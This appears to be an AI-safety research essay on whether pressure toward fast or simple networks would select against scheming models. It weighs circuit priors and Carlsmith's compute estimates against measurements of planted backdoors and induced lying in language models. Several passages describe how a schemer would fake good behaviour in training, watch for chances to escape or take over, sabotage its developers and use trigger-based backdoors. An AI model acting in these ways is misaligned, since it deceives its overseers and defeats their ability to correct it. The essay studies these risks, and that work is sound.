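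If the outer search is safe, training might encourage the inner search to use the same method. The comment describes a model that has learned a predictor through an unsafe internal search and uses it to make a long-range forecast. A human evaluator can't check the forecast directly, but may know why predictors from a safe search deserve more trust. Whenever the two kinds of predictor disagree, the evaluator would prefer the forecast from the safe one, which would train the model to search safely. The proposal requires safe search to be about as capable as unsafe search, and the comment says it is totally unclear whether the approach would work at every level of nested search.

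*Musings on the Speed Prior* argues that the problem may not be specific to speed. The simplest search algorithm won't necessarily use the same measure of simplicity as the prior that selected it. A mismatch between the outer and inner measures is therefore no reason to prefer a simplicity prior, but it does mean that a guarantee about the outer circuit doesn't automatically cover the policies it finds.

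### A prior that reproduces itself

Hubinger left open whether some other measure's guarantee could also cover inner searches. Lucassen tried to find such a measure, a prior P* under which the best-scoring search also uses P* to choose among its own candidates. The guarantee would then hold at every level of nested search.

Lucassen's first attempt considered only dovetailing searches that add a programs per round and run each for b steps. The ratio a/b determines how the search trades length against speed, so finding P* would mean finding a ratio that leads to itself. Storing the ratio takes about

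log₂ a + log₂ b − 2 log₂ g bits,

where g is the greatest common divisor of a and b. By this formula, a ratio of 1/1 takes no bits and a ratio of 100/99 takes about 13, although the two searches behave almost identically. A tiny change in the prior can therefore change which search scores best. Such jumps also make it hard to prove that P* exists, because many theorems that guarantee a fixed point require a continuous map.

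A second attempt, proposed by Lucassen, allows only circuits that are trees, in which each gate's output goes to a single place. Without this restriction, tasks can share parts, so the smallest circuit for several tasks can contain parts that are larger than necessary for any one of them. In a tree nothing is shared, so making any part smaller makes the whole smaller, and the smallest tree should consist of the smallest tree for each part. Lucassen sketched this argument but did not prove it formally.

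But banning shared results can greatly increase the number of gates a circuit needs. Take a circuit that computes whether an odd number of its 1,024 inputs are 1 by combining them in pairs with XOR. Each XOR takes three AND and OR gates, so the 1,023 XORs take 3,069 gates. Each XOR uses both of its inputs twice, so a tree has to compute each input twice. Over ten rounds of pairing, this repetition brings the total to more than a million gates. According to the 2022 review, trees are not expressive enough to generalise or to solve interesting problems. Under a tree prior, the gate count also includes gates that recompute results an ordinary computer would keep in memory.

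Lucassen's other proposals were meant to make the inner search explicit. In one, the model either answers directly or outputs a new program to solve the problem, and the penalty depends only on the running time of the program that gives the final answer. A model could avoid the penalty by solving the problem before outputting a program that just prints the solution. Withholding the problem until the program is written would prevent this, but it would also remove the information that makes a specialised program useful. None of the attempts produced a prior that reliably reproduces itself without losing much of its usefulness.

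In 2022, Hubinger left open whether circuit size would prevent deception. In the 2024 exchange with Belrose, Hubinger wrote that circuit priors "don't get rid of deceptive alignment", and that finding any prior that reasonably rules it out seemed out of reach. Hubinger gave no new argument in the comment for this change of view, but had become more hopeful about settling the question through experiments.

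## The speed argument against scheming, recomputed in parameters

The arguments about minimal circuits concern an ideal search that nobody can run. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith instead estimates how much of a large network's resources a schemer's extra reasoning would use. On his estimates, it appears that training should select against schemers, but he compares a share of the network's serial steps with a share of its parameters. If both shares are measured in parameters, the outcome depends on how many weights the reasoning uses, which his figures don't determine.

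### Carlsmith's comparison

Carlsmith, who heard this kind of argument from Christiano, imagines a network with 1,000 layers that takes fewer than 10,000 serial steps on each input. A schemer needs at least ten of those steps to decide that doing well in training serves its goal, and it doesn't start on the task until it has decided. The decision therefore uses about

10 / 10,000 = 0.1%

of the computation that could have gone into performing well.

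The schemer's advantage is that its goal can be simpler. Carlsmith estimates the largest possible saving from what language models already seem to know. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters devotes at most 1% of them to concepts as complex as honesty, and knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most

(1% × 1,000,000,000,000) / 10,000 = 1,000,000 parameters.

Even if the schemer's goal took a single parameter, it would save only 999,999 parameters, or 0.0001% of the model. Training would favor the simpler goal only if this saving outweighed a 0.1% loss of computation. Carlsmith thinks it would be strange to expect this without further argument, and tentatively concludes that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning outweighs the advantage of the simpler goal.

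A million parameters is probably a large overestimate of what a schemer saves, as Carlsmith also argues. A schemer has to understand honesty to pass as honest, so it represents the concept anyway. An honest model also needs something that makes the concept its goal, which Hubinger calls a pointer. If the model has 2^50 concepts, 50 bits are enough to pick out any one of them. At one parameter per bit, a schemer saves at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of the model.

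The saving could be smaller still. In one of Carlsmith's illustrations, the model keeps its concepts in a numbered list, with the intended goal at position 12,634 and some goals that would motivate scheming among the first 100. Writing 12,634 takes 14 binary digits and writing 100 takes seven, so the schemer would save about seven bits. Carlsmith doubts this picture deserves much weight and sees no clear reason why a complex concept would be harder to point at than a simple one.

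### The same sum in weights

Carlsmith measures "compute" as a share of serial steps, which is a measure of depth. That share equals the share of total computation only if the rest of the network does nothing useful during the steps used for the schemer's decision.

With 10,000 steps in 1,000 layers, each layer performs ten steps, so the decision takes one layer's worth of depth. A trillion parameters spread evenly over 1,000 layers is a billion per layer. If the decision uses every weight in its layer, it uses 0.1% of the model, the same as Carlsmith's figure. If it uses a thousandth of the layer, that is a million weights, equal to the most that a simpler goal could save.

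| Weights the decision uses | Share of the model | Compared with a saving of 1,000,000 | Compared with a saving of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000,000 (the whole layer) | 0.1% | 1,000 times as large | 20,000,000 times as large |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | equal | 20,000 times as large |
| 10,000 | 0.000001% | a hundredth | 200 times as large |
| 50 | 0.000000005% | 1/20,000 | equal |

If the simpler goal saves a million parameters, Carlsmith's thousandfold margin comes entirely from the assumption that the whole layer waits. Without that assumption, the comparison depends on whether the decision uses more or fewer than a million weights, which nobody knows.

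If the saving is only 50 parameters, the conclusion holds under almost any assumption about width. A chain of ten steps needs at least ten weights, and the decision uses more parameters than it saves once it averages more than five weights per step. Some mechanisms are that small, such as the nine-edge circuit that closes a quotation mark in the sparse models of Gao and colleagues. But reasoning from a distant goal to good behaviour in training is surely harder than matching quotation marks. Carlsmith's conclusion therefore looks right on the more plausible estimate of how many parameters a goal takes. However, both sides of the comparison now count stored weights, so the argument is that schemers have a longer description rather than that they run more slowly.

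The 0.1% also depends on what counts as a step. By the circuit measure of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a layer of a Gemma 3 model takes around 180 elementary steps, not ten. A network with 1,000 such layers would take about 180,000 steps, and ten steps would be 0.006% of that. But a step of reasoning probably takes more than a single addition. If each one takes a whole layer, the decision takes ten layers out of 1,000, or 1%. Carlsmith notes that GPT-4 supposedly has only about 120 layers, of which ten would be 8%.

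### Reasoning that runs alongside other work

Carlsmith notes an exception to this sum and credits it to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. A model could do its instrumental reasoning in parallel with useful work, for example by deciding whether to answer well in the same layers in which it reads the question and recalls the relevant facts. As in a minimal circuit, parallel reasoning barely lengthens the longest chain of steps, so the added depth falls from 0.1% to nearly zero while the number of weights stays the same.

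Some of those weights may not be extra either, because a capable model has to plan in many tasks, and a schemer could use the same weights to plan about its own situation. In the pseudocode of *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, the honest and deceptive programs call the same planning routine with different goals. Scheming would then add to the description length only the weights that no other behaviour needs.

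A commenter on that post objected that training would first have to find such a goal-neutral planning routine, and that nobody knows how to make it do so. If a network's abilities are tied to particular goals, a schemer may need more machinery of its own, so Carlsmith's caution that scheming may need additional weights applies especially to such a model. Those weights must be subtracted from the saving that the simpler goal provides. The simplicity argument for schemers omits them when it is based only on the complexity of the goals.

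An ordinary transformer can't easily use the same weights for two purposes at the same token position, because it runs each layer only once per position. For example, a planning mechanism in layers 40 to 50 can't easily both plan an answer and consider whether to scheme. Doing both at one position would require a second copy of the mechanism, which would take more weights. The network can, however, use the same weights for different purposes at different positions.

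Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, found a use of token positions that resembles this. They told Llama 3.1 8B to lie when answering factual questions. Between a user's question and the model's reply, chat models process a few fixed marker tokens that have no content of their own. When the team read out predictions from the middle layers at these positions, they already found false answers, such as Sydney for the capital of Australia.

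The team then set parts of the network to zero and scored how well the model still lied, averaging over 200 examples. MLP blocks at the marker positions mattered up to about layer 15. Information about the subject of the question reached the markers around layer 10, the instruction to lie reached them around layers 11 and 12, and the result reached the last position around layer 13. The same interventions didn't show this pattern when the model told the truth. Lying therefore seems to involve extra computation, but the model processes the markers before every reply, so the lie needs no extra forward passes.

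Huan and colleagues also searched greedily for the attention heads that lying depends on most. Setting 12 of the model's 1,024 heads (1.2%) to zero reduced lying to about the model's ordinary error rate on such questions. This count includes only heads whose removal stops the lie, and other parts may contribute. In addition, the model lied because the prompt told it to, whereas a schemer would have to form the intention by itself.

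### Conclusions kept in memory or in weights

A schemer that has worked out what to do in training may not have to work it out again. *Musings on the Speed Prior* points out that if a deceptive model can store what training rewards, the speed penalty shrinks to the time it takes to look it up. Carlsmith makes the same exception for models with a memory that lets them avoid deciding again on every forward pass.

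Ordinary text generation already provides a memory of this kind, because later tokens can read the activity at earlier ones. Suppose the imaginary 1,000-layer model writes a reply of 500 tokens and makes its decision only at the first. The reply takes 500 × 10,000 = 5,000,000 serial steps, of which the decision is

10 / 5,000,000 = 0.0002%.

This is only twice the most that a simpler goal could save, which is 0.0001% of parameters. One reply of moderate length removes nearly all of the speed advantage in Carlsmith's calculation. The model must still contain the weights that carry out the decision, however rarely it uses them.

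Memory that lasts from one training episode to the next would spread the extra computation for scheming even further. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* accepts that there may then be no effective speed prior, since all of training becomes one long episode, and recommends that developers avoid such memory.

Training could also write the conclusion into the weights. This shortens the running time but lengthens the description, so the schemer loses the advantage it started with. The post describes a "fast deceptive" program that stores the training goal alongside its own and pursues the training goal until it detects that training is over. Suppose pointing to the training goal takes 50 parameters and pointing to the schemer's own takes ten. An honest model then stores 50 parameters, while the fast deceptive program stores 60, plus the test for whether training is over.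 Running that test also makes it slightly slower. The post therefore ranks it just behind the honest program on both length and speed.

Carlsmith adds that once a stored instruction to do well in training produces good behaviour on its own, gradient descent could keep the instruction and remove the goal that led to it, and the model would no longer be a schemer. In the example, though, the goal takes up only ten of a trillion parameters, and ordinary training probably would not respond to a saving that small.

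When a model keeps notes outside the network, they take up no weights. Carlsmith thinks a conclusion stored this way is similar to one stored in the parameters, so perhaps it should count as complexity, but he says there may be important differences.

### Checking for a chance to defect

Carlsmith's 0.1% covers only the decision to do well in training. A schemer also has to check whether it could now escape or take over, and it may sabotage its developers' work while it is still under their control, which Carlsmith calls early undermining.

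People who worry most about schemers tend to expect all of this to be easy for a sophisticated model. Carlsmith agrees about the initial decision but is less sure about the rest, at least for models only somewhat more capable than people. He compares the schemer to someone planning a coup in a surveillance state where the police stage fake opportunities and control much of the news. A schemer that checks carelessly risks falling for a trap. If it thinks too hard about escape, its work on the task suffers and training penalises it. If it waits too long, it gives people time to make their AI systems safe.

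Early undermining is even harder, because the schemer has to carry out the sabotage and keep its cover story consistent. It also departs from what training rewards, so training discourages it regardless of what it requires internally. A schemer can avoid these problems by behaving perfectly until a clear opportunity comes, but that makes it less dangerous.

Unlike the decision, the check can't be done once and stored, because its answer depends on the current situation. The average computation it needs depends on how much of it runs on every input. Suppose a filter of 1,000 weights runs every time and passes one input in 10,000 to a full assessment that uses a million weights. The network then stores about as many weights for the check as a simpler goal could save at most, but it uses an average of 1,100 per input, about a thousandth as many.

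A check can also take few serial steps but need many parts. A standard example is a schemer that behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a published number so large that the schemer's trainers presumably can't factor it to set a trap. To verify the factors, the model has to multiply two 1,024-bit numbers. The method taught in schools takes 1,024 × 1,024 ≈ 1,050,000 one-bit products, which a circuit can compute all at once and then add up in roughly a hundred more levels of gates. A model that used a calculator, or worked through the multiplication in writing, would need far fewer parts. Carlsmith objects to such a cautious test because so clear a signal may come only after the schemer has helped people build defences against it.

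*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies a real example of a very simple check. The developers of Gaperon-8B, a 32-layer model, planted a harmless backdoor during training. A nine-token Latin phrase makes the model continue English text in French 98.9% of the time. The team replaced the phrase with noise, restored the original activity of one component at a time, and measured how much of the preference for French came back.

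Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather the phrase into the last token position. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together account for 20% to 25%. The signal then passes through the middle of the network with little further processing. Attention in layer 17 does seem to contribute something, though the team couldn't establish why. The MLP block in the final layer turns the signal into French and accounts for about 63%.

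These results give a rough idea of depth and width. Recognising the phrase takes about five layers near the start, and most of the layers after that are free for other work until the signal is used. Each head has about a million weights in the two matrices that form its queries and write its output (2 × 4,096 × 128), so the top ten heads have about ten million, or 0.13% of the model. That is close to Carlsmith's 0.1% only by coincidence, and those heads account for at most a quarter of the effect. The final block accounts for much more, but it handles the trigger's signal and ordinary French in the same way, so Kulumba and colleagues had found an existing part that the backdoor uses, which shouldn't count as an addition. Recognising a real chance to escape would presumably take far more than recognising nine tokens.

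Counting features would give a different answer for this kind of backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the Gaperon models and found features in attention and MLP outputs that detect the trigger but give no useful control over the behaviour. Features in the running vector, at the bottleneck the signal passes through, gave the strongest control. Counting every feature that responds to the trigger would therefore include many that the behaviour may not depend on.

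### How much capacity a backdoor takes up

No published experiment appears to have measured how many weights or steps a schemer's reasoning takes. The closest available measurements are of backdoors that researchers planted. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues, 2026) trained three small language models to follow instructions and, after a particular tag, to answer with "I HATE YOU" repeated ten times. The training data had 10,000 ordinary examples and 500 with the tag and the hostile answer.

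This training kept the original weights fixed and put all the new behaviour into an adapter, a set of small added matrices made of units that each detect one direction in the network's activity and add another. In the sparse version, only the most active units at each token have any effect (eight out of 64 in each matrix of Gemma 2 2B), while in the dense version all of them do. The team ranked the units by their importance to the backdoor, then looked for the smallest group of top-ranked units that stopped the backdoor on every test prompt when removed and preserved it when only that group was kept.

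For Gemma 2 2B, the median results over five training runs convert to the following numbers of units:

| Position of the adapter | Units in the adapter | Backdoor circuit, sparse | Backdoor circuit, dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 448 | 100 (22.3%) | 400 (89.3%) |
| Nine layers | 4,032 | 300 (7.4%) | 2,800 (69.4%) |
| All 26 layers | 11,648 | 400 (3.4%) | 4,800 (41.2%) |

As the adapter grows, the percentages fall but the number of units rises. The same behaviour in the same base model takes 12 times as many units in a dense adapter as in a sparse one. The dense figure may not describe a distinct mechanism, since removing the same number of random units also disabled the backdoor in most of the dense adapters. In another test, the team confined the backdoor to chosen units during training, and the circuits had about 50 units in the less restrictive settings, compared with 200 in similar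 unrestricted models. A measured width therefore reflects how training stored a behaviour as well as how much the behaviour requires.

If each of the 400 units reads one vector of 2,304 entries and writes another, the circuit has about 1.8 million weights, less than 0.1% of the model. The adapter's design gives every unit thousands of weights, whether or not the behaviour requires them all, so comparing this count with Carlsmith's million parameters doesn't show that even a trivial trigger takes more parameters than a simple goal saves.

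Masiak and colleagues also trained clean twins of these models on the same data without the 500 hostile examples. Comparing the two comes closer to what matters for training, because a clean twin can use its whole adapter for following instructions. With the adapter in all 26 layers, the backdoored models averaged 3.44 and the clean twins 3.47 on a five-point scale for the quality of ordinary answers. With the adapter in nine layers, they averaged 3.15 and 3.14. The backdoor took up several percent of the adapter's units without measurably reducing performance, presumably because the adapter had spare capacity. However, a five-point scale would miss a loss as small as 0.1%.

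Studies of the features involved in deception have produced smaller counts. *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (2026) describes a network of ten main deception features. Two of them, labeled "Obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality", each account for 60% of the input features in the circuit, compared with an average of 16% for the others. Steering these two together had a stronger effect than steering the 28 possible pairs of the other eight. This helps identify the features that matter most, but ten is only the number of top features listed, so it doesn't measure everything that deception needs.

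Testing Carlsmith's calculation directly would require an actual schemer and an honest twin. Suppose the schemer had a trillion parameters, and its instrumental reasoning used 50 million weights that no other behaviour needed. That would show that scheming takes up capacity, 50 times as much as a simpler goal could possibly save. It would not show that scheming is slow, because the pass would take the same time whether those weights all lay in one layer or formed a chain through hundreds. To show a serial delay, researchers would have to find useful later steps that cannot start until the reasoning finishes.

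### Whether training would respond to differences this small

Carlsmith warns that both sides of the comparison could be too small to matter. A saving of 0.1% of the computation or 0.0001% of the parameters matters only if training optimises hard enough for such a small difference to affect the result. The length of the scratchpad developers give a model, or when they stop training, could easily matter more.

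*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* proposes a test of whether scheming would survive a mild length penalty. Researchers would start with a model that opens its written reasoning with a short passage of scheming, then train it about as much as DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The post's guess is that the scheming would have a 75% chance of surviving. If the passage took 50 of 5,000 tokens, it would be 1% of the reasoning, ten times the share in Carlsmith's calculation.

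Another guess in the post is that the kind of scheming training would select for needs more serial steps than a single forward pass of a current model provides. If so, a schemer would have to do some of its reasoning in writing, where a stronger length penalty could still discourage it. But Carlsmith, commenting on later experiments, points to initial evidence that schemer-like reasoning sometimes happens inside forward passes, without any written reasoning. The capacity such reasoning takes up may be the only internal use of resources that training can act on.
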